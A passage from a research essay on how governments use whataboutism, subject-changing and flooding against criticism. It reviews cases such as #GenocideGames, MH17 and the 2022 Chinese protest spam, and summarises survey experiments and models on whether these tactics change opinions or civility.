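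The volume of posts may have mattered more than what they argued. Albert Zhang, an ASPI researcher, reported that the operators created many accounts resembling the group's Twitter profile and repeated the phrase "Chinese transnational policing" so often that Twitter blocked it, which stopped genuine users from discussing the report in those words. If that is right, the operators got Twitter to suppress the subject for them. This is the most direct evidence for the spam-filter theory of #GenocideGames, though it comes from one researcher's thread.

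Covert accounts linked to China have regularly accused the United States of misconduct. *Gaming public opinion* (Zhang, Hoja and Latimore, 2023), an ASPI report funded by the US State Department, documents coordinated accounts that accused Washington of "cyber hegemony". In October 2019, after the basketball executive Daryl Morey tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong, thousands of Chinese-linked accounts replied with personal attacks, claims about sovereignty and complaints of American hypocrisy. These replies were probably not the main reason Morey apologised, since Chinese sponsors and broadcasters were threatening the NBA's income at the time.

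### Rival stories

Some campaigns respond to an accusation by changing the subject. The Chinese virologist Li-Meng Yan claimed that a laboratory in China had created the Covid-19 virus. Prominent researchers had already rebutted the claim, but instead of citing them, tens of thousands of tweets in the spring of 2021 attacked Yan under the hashtag #StopAsianHate and presented her claim as racism against Asians. ASPI linked the tweets to a Chinese state operation. The charge of racism was a red herring because whether Yan's claim encouraged racism has no bearing on where the virus came from.

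Russia's best-known deflections mostly stay on the subject of the criticism. On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, the Russian defence ministry claimed that a Ukrainian fighter jet had approached the airliner. It also pointed to Ukrainian missile launchers in the area. State television later broadcast a faked satellite image of a jet firing at the plane. International investigators traced the launcher that fired the missile to a Russian army brigade. The ministry and the broadcaster acted openly, but the Internet Research Agency joined in covertly. The Dutch magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* reported in 2019 that the agency's fake accounts had posted tens of thousands of tweets in the days after the crash, many with hashtags blaming Kyiv.

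In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury. *Weaponising News* (Gordon Ramsay and Sam Robertshaw, King's College London, 2019) examined 735 articles that the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik published over the following four weeks. It found 138 separate narratives about the poisoning, many of which contradicted each other.

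These stories deflect by moving the blame, much as the trolls' theories about Boris Nemtsov's murder did. They address the question of who fired the missile or brought the poison, so they are not red herrings in the sense used here. The contradictions between them are the best evidence that the outlets cared more about creating doubt than about establishing an alternative, but this evidence isn't conclusive. Any newsroom covering a mystery for four weeks will report conflicting theories, so the figure of 138 would be more informative alongside a count from outlets with no stake in the case.

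Russian trolls have also deflected criticism from a foreign politician. On 7 October 2016, a month before the American presidential election, *The Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Donald Trump boasted of groping women. The Associated Press (2017) analysed about 36,000 tweets from accounts that Twitter had identified to Congress as Russian. Within hours of the tape's publication, one account posing as an American patriot used whataboutism to defend Trump, complaining about the coverage and asking why the media didn't discuss Hillary Clinton's past legal defence of a rapist. Other accounts promoted emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman, which WikiLeaks began releasing within an hour of the tape.

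The question about Clinton was plainly a response to the tape. It is harder to judge whether the accounts promoted the emails for the same reason, because they had been advertising a forthcoming WikiLeaks release for days. They would probably have promoted it that evening whatever the *Post* had published.

### Covert operations by democracies

The American military ran a covert campaign against China's vaccines from the spring of 2020 to the middle of 2021, as Reuters revealed in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Reuters identified at least 300 Twitter accounts, many posing as Filipinos, that disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, often under a Tagalog hashtag meaning "China is the virus". The attribution is unusually good because former officials described the programme, a senior defence official acknowledged it, and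 X, formerly Twitter, removed the accounts after Reuters asked about them.

Deflection was part of this campaign, but probably a minor part. The Pentagon defended its online activity partly by pointing out that China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading the virus. Answering that charge with "China is the virus" is crude whataboutism. Telling Filipinos to distrust Sinovac doesn't answer the charge, and looks like an ordinary attack on a rival's reputation. One officer told Reuters that because the United States had done poorly at sharing its own vaccines, its remaining option was to disparage China's. This suggests a wish to draw attention away from an American failure, although the posts could work even if no one had criticized the United States.

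According to *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (2024), Meta has removed other Western networks that originated in France and Canada. Meta linked the French network, which it removed in December 2020, to people associated with the French military. The network's fake accounts in the Central African Republic and Mali supported French policy and argued with a rival Russian network, and each side accused the other of running fake accounts.

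The published record probably understates such operations. The main platforms are American companies, and according to Reuters, Facebook raised its concerns about the U.S. military's accounts privately with the Pentagon in 2020. No democracy is publicly known to have done anything comparable to the flooding of #GenocideGames, but that could reflect what platforms chose to publish as well as what governments did.

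### The spam that hid the Chinese protests

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people blamed Covid restrictions for hindering the victims' escape, and protests spread to other cities. Twitter searches for those cities' Chinese names returned page after page of advertisements for escorts and gambling.

The Washington Post's *Twitter grapples with Chinese spam obscuring news of protests* (2022) reported that researchers believed the spam was meant to reduce the flow of news. Some of the accounts had been dormant for months or years. An anonymous analyst calculated that more than 70% of the spam accounts had only recently begun tweeting heavily, according to Inquirer Technology's *Mature Content Hides China Protest News On Twitter*. Alex Stamos, director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said the findings pointed to an intentional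 attack. The suspicion was reasonable because Chinese networks had flooded hashtags before and Twitter had just lost most of the staff who handled foreign influence operations.

Doubts appeared within a week. Semafor's *Twitter's Chinese "sex bots" may just be sex bots* (2022) pointed out that Chinese-language searches for Berlin and London turned up similar advertisements. When a Semafor reporter contacted one of the escort services, someone asked where in Beijing the client was. Stamos now acknowledged that Twitter's spam controls might simply be breaking down outside English.

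The most damaging objection came from Stamos's own institute, the Stanford Internet Observatory. In *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, David Thiel argued that much of the surge was an illusion. Platforms take days to find and delete spam, so a search made today finds nearly all of yesterday's spam but only part of last week's. Suppose spammers post 50,000 tweets every day and Twitter deletes half of them after three days. A search would then show 25,000 a day until three days ago and 50,000 a day since, even though the spammers were posting at the same rate throughout.

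Thiel tested this by repeating a search for 39 Chinese cities:

- The first search, on 29 November, showed a peak of about 70,000 tweets on the 28th. By 8 December nearly half of them had disappeared.
- A two-week search showed that the spam had been common well before the fire, with a lull just before the protests.
- A search on 4 December found even more spam in the preceding two days, when the protests had largely ended.

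Thiel also noted that new accounts and long-dormant ones are normal in commercial spam, because sellers constantly replace the accounts they lose. A government trying to hide protests would more likely have targeted protest hashtags than the names of whole cities.

*The New York Times* reached a similar conclusion by contacting the advertisers. According to posts on the Mastodon account veryvickyxu, one business offered a month-long campaign with 200 bots for about $1,400. Some state involvement remained possible, and NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* (2022) quoted Linvill, who suspected that there was "something in that data" but thought it very hard to separate out. By 2024, the same spam was burying Chinese-language search results for "Australia" on a day when a Chinese spy was in the news. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress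 speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) concluded that the 2022 spammers had really been selling something. Accounts advertising gambling never advertised sex, and vice versa, which suggests many separate businesses.

This weakens any attribution that rests on how accounts look. The case against the #GenocideGames accounts also relied partly on missing followers and recent creation dates, but it still holds because the accounts chose a political hashtag of little use to advertisers and Twitter connected them to a known network. Spam and state operations can also overlap. DFRLab found signs that people harassing the journalist Vicky Xu, probably for the Chinese state, had bought accounts from the same vendors as the spammers, for less than fifty cents each.

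X reopened the dispute in early 2026, when its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that China floods searches with pornography whenever there is political unrest and controls 5 to 10 million accounts. X can see data that Thiel could not, so the claim deserves some weight. But Bier made it in a reply to users and published no evidence, which The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* criticized. His claim also doesn't explain why the spam in 2022 began before the fire and outlasted the protests. Beijing may have adopted the method later, as Thiel had told *The New York Times* a government might.

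Outsiders could once check such claims better because platforms released data. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of platform takedowns and influence operations from 2019 to 2024, many of them using such data. Without X's data, researchers could still test part of Bier's claim by choosing search terms in advance and collecting the results as they appear, before X deletes any. If the spam rose with each protest and fell afterwards, the pattern would be hard to explain as coincidence.

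## Does whataboutism change minds, and which replies blunt it?

Whataboutism can change minds, at least when the comparison is true. In the main experiments, Americans became much less likely to approve of their government's criticism of another country after reading that the United States had recently done something similar. No reply from the US government fully undid the effect, though admitting the fault and describing a reform helped in one scenario. Nearly all of this evidence comes from online surveys about invented events, so whataboutism's usual effect is less certain.

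Earlier experiments measured only how reasonable people find the move. Frans van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels tested small groups of high school students, and Bhatia and Oaksford tested 140 people. In both studies, one speaker made a one-sentence argument, and another responded with a *tu quoque*, a logical counterargument, or a personal attack calling the first speaker stupid or dishonest. Participants usually rated the *tu quoque* as more reasonable than the other personal attack but less reasonable than the counterargument. The differences between replies were clear for political and personal topics but not for scientific ones. Neither study included a speaker who stayed silent, so the ratings may partly reflect approval of answering at all. People can also find a reply reasonable without changing their opinion of the accusation.

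### Testing the comparison on Americans

The political scientists Chow and Levin measured opinions directly in two survey experiments, published in 2024 and documented in *Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes*. According to *6+1 Questions* (2024), a Duck of Minerva blog interview, the idea came partly from Levin's media interviews about election interference. Whataboutism kept coming up in them, especially after Vladimir Putin answered allegations of Russian meddling in 2017 by citing Washington's own record.

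In a survey conducted in August and September 2021, each of 2,452 American adults read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, it held refugees in overcrowded centres where guards reportedly assaulted them, and planned to deport them all, including unaccompanied children. The foreign government was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In both stories, the United States condemned the government and threatened punishment.

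The accused government then declined to comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of double standards. The last response came in three versions:

- **A similar, recent misdeed:** at least 23 American interventions in foreign elections since 2000, or the treatment of migrants at the Mexican border.
- **A similar but old misdeed:** at least 23 election interventions between 1946 and 1959, or the internment of Japanese Americans and the return of Jewish refugees to Nazi Germany.
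- **An unrelated misdeed:** the torture of terrorism suspects at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere.

Respondents then said whether they approved of how the US government had behaved and whether they would support economic sanctions. The table compares each response with "no comment".

| Response | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | No clear change | No clear change |
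| Unrelated misdeed | Down 7 points | No clear change |
| Similar but old misdeed | Down 13 points | Down 9 points |
| Similar, recent misdeed | Down 18 points | Down 10 points |

Citing the similar, recent misdeed lowered approval in every political group, by 14 points among Democrats, 16 among Republicans and 24 among independents. Republicans' support for sanctions did not clearly fall.

The age of the misdeed seems to matter less than its similarity. For sanctions, the old misdeed did almost as much damage as the recent one. For approval, the gap between the old and recent misdeeds was about 3 points in the election scenario and about 7 in the refugee scenario. The election scenario is the better test of age because its two versions mentioned the same number of interventions and differed only in the dates. In the refugee scenario, the misdeeds also differed in kind and gravity.

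The unrelated misdeed, torture, is the experiment's nearest equivalent to a red herring, and its effect is unclear. The average fall of 7 points combines a fall of about 12 in the election scenario with one of about 2 in the refugee scenario, where the change was not statistically significant for any of the three countries. A pretest with 722 other people may help explain the difference. They rated torture as less similar to the refugee abuses than America's own treatment of refugees was, but about as similar to the election meddling at issue as America's own meddling was. Some respondents may therefore have seen the torture charge as relevant to election meddling, perhaps because both involve a government breaking rules abroad.

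This red herring also changes the subject only partly, because it still accuses the critic of something serious. These experiments do not show how a more complete change of subject would work, such as a government responding by praising its new railways.

### Why approval fell

Chow and Levin considered three explanations. Americans might decide that the accused country was no worse than their own, that the United States was the wrong country to police others, or that its criticism was insincere. The researchers asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement of each idea. The statement about sincerity, for example, was that the criticism reflected "a genuine US government commitment" to democracy or human rights.

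They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall in approval each belief could account for, based on how much the whataboutist reply changed the belief and how closely the belief was tied to approval. Lost credibility accounted for about 32% of the effect of citing a similar, recent misdeed, or roughly 5 percentage points. Doubts about America's fitness to police others accounted for 12%, and moral equivalence for 5%.

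These percentages are less certain than the falls in approval. Chow and Levin randomly assigned the replies but not the beliefs, so an existing dislike of the US government might have led someone both to doubt its sincerity and to disapprove of its behaviour. In their tests for such hidden influences, the credibility result held up best and the moral equivalence result was fragile. Even if all three percentages are right and do not overlap, they leave about half of the effect unexplained.

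Respondents' own explanations also point to credibility. Those who had read about a recent, similar misdeed were more likely to complain of hypocrisy, and one wrote, "Pot calling the kettle black." Others saw the hypocrisy and approved anyway, including one who acknowledged America's double standards on elections and torture but thought the country "should still use its influence" to protect democracy.

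This resembles the justified suspicion that Barceló Aspeitia defends. Respondents who became more suspicious after reading a true and relevant fact were not obviously making a mistake. The experiment shows that whataboutism weakens support for the critic, which is what the accused government wants. It doesn't show that people came to think bribing a French candidate was acceptable.

### Does it matter who makes the comparison?

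Chow and Levin expected a friendly country to be more persuasive than a hostile one, but found almost no difference between Germany and Russia. Approval of US behaviour fell by 22 points when Germany made the comparison and by 21 when Russia did. Support for sanctions fell by 8 and 12 points respectively.

Turkey was an exception, but only in the refugee scenario, where approval of the American criticism was 45% after "no comment" and 44% after the similar, recent comparison. Chow and Levin suspect that respondents already knew about Turkey's part in the Syrian refugee crisis. The figures fit this idea. Approval started more than 10 points lower for Turkey than for Russia or Germany, so Turkey had less to gain from a comparison.

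The wording of the replies helps explain the surprising result for Russia and Germany. Every whataboutist reply came with a statement that "experienced independent factcheckers" had confirmed the charge, so readers only had to trust the fact-checkers, not Russia. Chow and Levin make the related point that people may believe an untrustworthy speaker when they can verify the message elsewhere. Without the fact-checkers, Russia might well have been less persuasive than Germany.

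All the speakers were also government officials speaking openly. Covert operations more often use personas, such as a fake American who asks why Washington is lecturing anyone. In a pilot with 425 people, Chow and Levin varied whether a domestic or foreign speaker questioned the criticism and found no significant difference, but the pilot was too small to rule out a modest advantage for a speaker who seems to be from the audience's own country.

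### What can the critic say back?

In January 2022, Chow and Levin surveyed another 3,200 Americans to see whether a US reply would help. They used only the similar, recent misdeeds, and some respondents also read one of three replies from a State Department spokesperson:

- **Dismissal:** the accused country was raising "irrelevant issues" as a distraction.
- **Justification:** American election interventions had promoted democracy, or the United States had accepted more than 3.3 million refugees since 1975.
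- **Admission with reform:** the United States had reviewed its policy on election interference, or had investigated the complaints about the Mexican border and improved conditions.

The follow-up closely reproduced the original result. The table combines both scenarios.

| What respondents read | Approved of US behaviour | Supported sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| "No comment" from the accused government | 58% | 59% |
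| Whataboutism, no US reply | 39% | 48% |
| Whataboutism, then dismissal | 42% | 50% |
| Whataboutism, then justification | 44% | 52% |
| Whataboutism, then admission with reform | 46% | 54% |

The best reply recovered only 7 of the 19 points of lost approval, and none of the gains was statistically significant when Chow and Levin combined the scenarios. Replies worked better in the refugee scenario, where justification recovered 8 points of approval and admission 11, and both also raised support for sanctions. In the election scenario, no reply made a clear difference.

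Chow and Levin suggest that Americans trust their government more on human rights than on national security. Another possible explanation is the wording of the replies. On refugees, the spokesperson cited actions, saying that the government had investigated abuses at the border and taken measures to help refugees. On elections, the spokesperson promised only that American conduct would match "America's democratic values", and never quite admitted interfering. The two justifications differ in the same way, since the refugee reply gave a number people could check, while the election reply claimed good motives. If whataboutism works mainly by making people doubt a government's motives, another statement about its motives is unlikely to help much. An experiment could test this by offering a concrete reform in the election scenario, such as a law banning secret payments to foreign candidates.

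Dismissal, which amounts to calling the deflection whataboutism, is perhaps the most natural response. It undid the least of the whataboutism's effect in the combined results, although the differences between the three replies are too small to rank them with confidence. Its weakness makes sense here because the spokesperson called a closely related misdeed irrelevant just after fact-checkers had confirmed it. The same words might work better when the misdeed really is irrelevant.

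Whataboutism may also matter less when people have strong reasons of their own to support punishment. The follow-up took place about a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, when American media were already discussing sanctions. Whataboutism from Russia lowered approval of the US criticism from 58% to 46%, but support for sanctions fell only from 64% to 58%, which was not statistically significant. When the whataboutism came from Germany, support for sanctions fell from 57% to 41%.

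### Denials are easier to answer than justifications

Experiments on other official excuses help show why whataboutism is hard to rebut. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) told about 2,800 Americans that an unnamed government might have invaded its neighbour or imprisoned its opponents. The government either declined to comment or gave one of three excuses: that it was not responsible, that the law was obsolete or illegitimate, or that special circumstances, such as a terrorist threat, justified its actions. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body.

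Denials made people less certain that the government was guilty and reduced their willingness to punish it by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Claims of special circumstances reduced that willingness more, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. They made people less outraged by what had happened, but no less certain about it. Attacking the law had no clear effect on willingness to punish.

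The UN's evidence fully cancelled the effect of denials, but its rebuttal of the claim of special circumstances recovered only about a third of the lost support for punishment. Reminding respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias made no clear difference in either case.

A similar experiment on 285 foreign-policy officials from several countries produced much the same pattern. It partly fills a gap in the research on whataboutism, since Chow and Levin told Duck of Minerva that they would have liked to survey American political elites but lacked the resources. The officials were a self-selected group, however, as only 2% of the roughly 22,000 people Morse and Pratt contacted on LinkedIn took part. Claims of special circumstances seemed to sway officials from richer countries such as the United States and Britain but not those from countries such as India and Nigeria, though the sample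 was too small to establish the difference.

Morse and Pratt did not test whataboutism, but like a claim of special circumstances, it doesn't depend on disputing what happened. Evidence that troops crossed a border refutes a government's denial, but it doesn't answer the charge that Washington has done the same, especially if that charge is true.

The denial in Chow and Levin's experiment probably failed for a related reason. Their election story said American intelligence had "discovered" the secret payments, which left little room for doubt, whereas Morse and Pratt said only that troops "may have invaded". A government therefore has more reason to choose whataboutism when the evidence against it is strong, because whataboutism works even when everyone accepts the facts.

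### From the survey to the real world

The biggest difference between Chow and Levin's stories and ordinary news is that fact-checkers in the stories confirmed the counter-accusation. Nobody in the stories pointed out any weakness in the comparison either, whereas critics in the argument over the Minsk diversion pointed out how the Morales case differed. The experiments therefore come close to a best case for whataboutism and don't show how well a false or strained comparison would work.

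The stories were also hypothetical, which may have made opinions easier to move. Some evidence comes from a real conflict. Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, surveyed Americans on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and again two years later. Some of Russia's false justifications reduced support for sanctions and military aid, especially emotionally evocative ones. Official excuses can therefore affect opinions about a war people are following in the news, although these were false claims about the war's origins rather than true comparisons.

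Another limitation is that Chow and Levin asked for opinions immediately after respondents had read the reply. Some of the 18-point drop might have disappeared within a week, as people forgot the story or heard other arguments. But repetition could strengthen the effect, since a real government can make the same comparison for months. Surveying the same people again would be a cheap way to find out whether the effect lasts.

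Respondents also had to read the reply, whereas people on social media can scroll past. The similar, recent comparison lowered approval by 25 points among respondents who did well on questions about the stories. Among the rest, the drop was 3 points and not statistically significant. This second group was small, but it may be more like the audience for a foreign ministry's statement.

People who choose to read a message may also react to it differently from people who would avoid it. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, asked Chinese internet users whether they would read a story about American criticism of China's early response to Covid-19. The less nationalist users were more likely to choose it, and reading it did not change their views. Among those who would have avoided it, the criticism increased support for the Chinese government. An ordinary survey experiment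 would have combined the two groups and found a backlash that might never occur if people chose their own news. Experiments could similarly overstate the effect of whataboutism if the Americans who seek out Russian statements already think their government is hypocritical.

### Comparisons for a home audience

No published study seems to have repeated Chow and Levin's experiment outside the United States. The closest evidence comes from China, where the government uses American misconduct to defend itself to its own citizens. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) examined the *People's Daily* from 1979 to 2023. In the four weeks after American criticism of human rights in China, the newspaper published almost twice as many stories about race in the United States as at other times.

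He then ran two experiments, in 2018 and 2019, with 409 and 974 Chinese respondents. Some read about discrimination against minorities in the United States, and others read neutral information about minorities around the world. Reading about discrimination made people view the United States more negatively and China more positively, as the Chinese government would hope. But it also made them more supportive of minority rights and more likely to say that minorities faced discrimination in China. In the first experiment, support for minority rights rose by 0.14 on a four-point scale.

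The respondents did not read an American accusation first, so this tests the material used in whataboutism rather than the full exchange. It still shows a drawback for the government that the American surveys could not detect. To accuse a critic of racism, a government must treat racism as wrong, and its own citizens may then apply that standard at home.

In April 2022, during Shanghai's Covid lockdown, Chinese social media users took over a government-promoted hashtag that called the United States the country with the world's biggest human rights deficit. They filled it with complaints about China and added the phrase "Call me by your name", the title of a film, to suggest that the description really belonged to their own country. The hashtag received more than 580 million views in one night. It briefly gave people a way to express criticism in a country where censors remove most direct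 criticism.

### How whataboutism could destroy civility

Whataboutism might also change how people behave, even if it persuades nobody. Eliaz and Spiegler (2026), in *Whataboutism*, explore this with a mathematical model of two rival political camps. Their subject is offensive speech within a society, such as mocking an opponent's family, rather than disputes between states. The model works as follows:

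1. A member of one camp gets a chance to insult the other. People differ in how much satisfaction they would get from the insult.
2. If the person goes ahead, a randomly chosen member of either camp can condemn the insult or let it pass. Anyone in the insulter's camp who lets it pass counts as a supporter and can face condemnation too. This continues until somebody condemns the camp's behaviour.
3. Condemnation from one's own camp always hurts. Condemnation from the other camp hurts only if the person cannot rebut it.
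4. To rebut it, the person chooses an equally or more sensitive situation and recalls a random episode from it. The rebuttal works if a member of the critic's camp delivered an insult in that episode and nobody else in that camp condemned it.

Suppose that *x* is the share of people who refrain from insults and condemn them on their own side, and *p* is the chance that a member of the other camp condemns an insult when given the opportunity. The chance that a rebuttal works is then

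(1 − *x*) × *p* / (*p* + *x*).

The first part is the chance that the insult came from a member of the rival camp. The second is the chance that the condemnation came from the victims rather than the insulter's own side. If nobody condemns their own side, *x* is zero and every rebuttal works. The more people condemn their own side, the harder it is to find a good example.

In the model, the satisfaction of delivering an insult varies across people, spread evenly between 0 and *g*, on a scale where the harm of being condemned is 1. The model assumes that *g* is slightly above 1, so a few fanatics would always deliver the insult, even if condemnation were certain. Everyone else weighs the satisfaction against the expected harm.

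When rebuttals are impossible, the share who behave civilly is

*x* = *p* / (2*g* − 1),

which is always above zero. When rebuttals are possible, this share is multiplied by (*p* − 2*g* + 2), which is always less than 1. If that factor is zero or negative, nobody behaves civilly.

For example, suppose *p* is 0.6 and *g* is 1.1, which makes about 9% of people fanatics. Without whataboutism, half the population would behave civilly. With it, only a fifth would, and rebuttals would work 60% of the time. If *g* rises to 1.3, about 23% of people are fanatics, and the share behaving civilly falls to 37.5% without whataboutism and to zero with it.

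The collapse comes from a feedback loop that doesn't require anyone to be fooled or persuaded. When members of one camp stop condemning their own side, they give the other camp examples to use in its rebuttals. Insults then have milder consequences for the other camp, whose members also stop condemning one another, which gives the first camp examples in turn.

Total incivility is always a possible outcome of the model, because condemnation has no effect if everyone can rebut it. But that outcome is unstable when the factor above is positive. If a few people start condemning their own side, some rebuttals fail, insults carry a greater penalty, and civility recovers to the level given by the formula. When the factor is negative, a few such people are not enough, and the model returns to total incivility.

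Norms break down first in the least sensitive situations, where insults are more satisfying and victims take less offence. Polarisation weakens norms further. Eliaz and Spiegler represent it as an increase in both the satisfaction and the offence that insults cause. In the example with *g* at 1.1, raising both by a tenth reduces civility from 20% to about 11%. Without whataboutism, it would fall only from 50% to about 46%.

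These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real society. The result depends on strong assumptions, above all that a successful rebuttal removes the whole cost of being condemned by the other side. The model also ranks situations only by how sensitive they are. Chow and Levin's respondents seem to have cared about similarity as well, since torture is at least as serious as election meddling but citing it did less damage.

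The mechanism still suggests that criticising one's own side has a benefit the survey experiments could not measure. An American politician who condemns abuses at the Mexican border may do little to help that week's argument about refugees, but each such condemnation makes it harder for the next government accused of abuses to claim that Americans object only when foreigners commit them.

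## Does changing the subject or flooding a discussion work?

Changing the subject can work, at least within a single conversation. When paid Russian trolls joined political threads on a blogging site, the other users talked less about the war in Ukraine, though they hardly took up the government's themes. Evidence that flooding works is thinner, because researchers have measured how much material governments put out far more often than they have measured what readers missed as a result. Governments can also blur or shift blame, and the effects range from substantial to barely detectable.

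### Trolls in the comment threads

In March 2015, the independent Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* published a leaked list of accounts used by paid commenters (trolls) on LiveJournal, a blogging platform long popular with Russian dissidents. Sobolev (2019), in *Dictators in the Spotlight*, used the roughly 700 account names to find posts on which the trolls had commented. He collected about 180,000 posts and seven million comments from 2014 and early 2015, then excluded posts written by trolls or news bots. Of the roughly 80,000 posts left, about 12,000 were about Russia's conflicts with Ukraine and the West, and about 8,000 were about the economic crisis.

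In one of the threads, from August 2014, the Orthodox deacon Andrei Kuraev complained that Russia's ban on European food would make Lent less pleasant, and said he would stock up on olives while he could. Readers discussed the ban until a troll remarked that Crimea, which Russia had annexed that spring, was a perfect place to grow olives. The remark diverted the thread if the others then talked about growing olives, and promoted the government's agenda if they talked about the benefits of having Crimea.

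To measure this across thousands of threads, Sobolev used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. The software finds clusters of words that tend to occur together, treats each cluster as a topic, and estimates what share of a text belongs to each. He then proceeded as follows:

1. He deleted the trolls' own comments, so the results describe only what other people wrote.
2. He pooled the remaining comments into half-hour blocks, covering up to five hours before and after the first troll comment.
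3. He estimated how much of each block belonged to an anti-government topic and how much to a pro-government one.
4. He fitted one trend to the blocks before the troll arrived and another to the blocks after, and measured the jump between them.

The last step resembles regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden break in a gradual trend. Threads drift even without trolls, and a simple before-and-after comparison would include that drift in the trolls' estimated effect.

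In political threads, the anti-government share had been rising until a troll arrived. It then fell by 15 percentage points and stayed flat, while the pro-government share rose by only about one point. In economic threads, the trolls made no difference, perhaps because it is hard to distract people from rising prices they can see for themselves.

Since the shares of all topics add up to 100%, nearly all the lost share must have gone to subjects that were neither for nor against the government. Sobolev describes whataboutism as a way of diverting a thread, but he would count a turn from Russia's support for Ukrainian rebels to America's wars in the Middle East as promotion. If the model captured such turns, the trolls mostly got people to stop discussing the war and rarely got them to discuss American misdeeds.

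The label "anti-government" fits the topic that shrank only loosely, because supporters of the war would also use its leading words, which were "war", "Ukraine", "military", "Donbas", "Donetsk" and "Boeing" (presumably a reference to Flight 17). A thread would also count as diverted if people stopped discussing the war to accuse the newcomer of being paid. That would still suit the trolls' employer, and it resembles the "neutrollization" that Kurowska and Reshetnikov described.

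The estimate also assumes that trolls arrived at close to random times. If they tended to join when an argument was most heated, talk of the war might have declined without them. Sobolev replies that these trolls had fixed shifts and many comments to write, and that their arrival times showed no relation to a thread's length or direction. He also ran the same analysis on ordinary users, treating them as trolls, and found no effect. The economic threads also support the assumption, since a habit of joining heated arguments would probably have produced a false effect there too.

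Unlisted trolls might have distorted the results by passing as ordinary users. To check, Sobolev trained a classifier on the posts of known trolls and random bloggers, then applied it to 650 other participants in the threads. It rated fewer than 3% of them as more likely than not to be trolls.

According to a Jordan Center talk notice, *How Pro-Government "Trolls" Influence Online Conversations in Russia*, Sobolev later used a different method. He combined matching, which compares cases that were similar to begin with, and difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If heated threads tend to cool on their own, similar threads without a troll should cool too, so the comparison removes that effect. He again found that the trolls were much better at stopping or diverting political discussions than at promoting the government's agenda. The 15-point figure comes from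 the dissertation's earlier method.

### A president's tweets

A head of state can also try to divert the press. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the President's Tweets to Understand Political Diversion in the Age of Social Media*, examined Donald Trump's first two years in office. For most of that time, special counsel Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. The researchers counted mentions of the investigation in *The New York Times* and on ABC News, and how often Trump tweeted the words "jobs", "China" and "immigration", which represented his preferred subjects.

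Each additional ABC headline about the investigation was associated with about 0.2 more uses of those words, and each additional use was associated with about 0.4 fewer mentions of the investigation in the next day's *Times*.

Diversion could produce this sequence, but so could other things. If the administration announced tariffs on Chinese goods, Trump might tweet about China while the *Times* gave the tariffs space that would otherwise have gone to Mueller. Coverage of Mueller would then have fallen even if Trump hadn't tweeted. Stories also tend to fade after a day of heavy coverage.

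Lewandowsky and colleagues added statistical controls and repeated the analysis for subjects that posed no threat to Trump, such as Brexit. The pattern didn't appear for those subjects, so an ordinary rhythm in the news is an unlikely explanation. This test doesn't rule out the tariff example, because a White House that wanted to escape the Mueller story could time its announcements to compete with it, in which case the policy would be the diversion rather than the tweets. Trump might also have tweeted about his favourite subjects because the coverage annoyed him, not to distract anyone. The researchers describe their findings as consistent with successful diversion and accept that they don't prove it.

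### Small costs of finding things out

Flooding can work without persuading anyone if people give up easily when looking for information. Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers who studied the Zhanggong emails, argues this in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014). People have far more to read than they have time for, so a government can keep information from most of them by making it slightly harder to reach. She calls this "friction" when the government slows, blocks or removes the information, and "flooding" when it puts out distracting material.

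Both methods have the advantage that people may not notice them. Obvious censorship can draw people towards whatever the government is hiding, as Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*. When China blocked Instagram, many people who had never evaded the country's internet controls started doing so.

Roberts's opening example of friction is Google. In 2010 the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results, and the government began to slow Google's services, at one point letting through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and Google Plus. People who were patient or had software for evading the controls could still use the services. But Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Most of the young Gmail users she interviewed in the summer of 2010 had switched to Chinese providers, and many people didn't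 know that the government was causing the delays.

Losing three requests in four is more than a small inconvenience, however, and some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu. Google's own market research is better evidence of what a small inconvenience does. Slowing searches by 0.4 seconds reduced their number by 0.44%, which matters to a company that sells advertising but wouldn't hide much from the public.

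Roberts has stronger evidence from the timing of protests. She compared online discussion of 120 self-immolations between 2011 and 2013, most or all of them protests over Tibet. Discussion lasted longer for those that took place at weekends, when censorship was lighter. The protesters are unlikely to have chosen dates based on the level of censorship, so lighter censorship is a plausible cause of the longer discussion, although people may also have more time to post at weekends.

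To study flooding, Roberts identified the main propaganda themes in Chinese newspapers, measured how closely the papers coordinated their articles, and counted Google results for those articles. Closer coordination was associated with more results. A government that controls many newspapers can therefore probably fill search pages with its own material, unless the papers coordinate most on subjects that would have spread anyway. But the number of results for official articles does not measure whether readers saw less of anything else. The case that flooding keeps information from people rests largely on an analogy with friction. If a slow page puts people off, several pages of irrelevant results probably do too.

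### How much junk hides a post?

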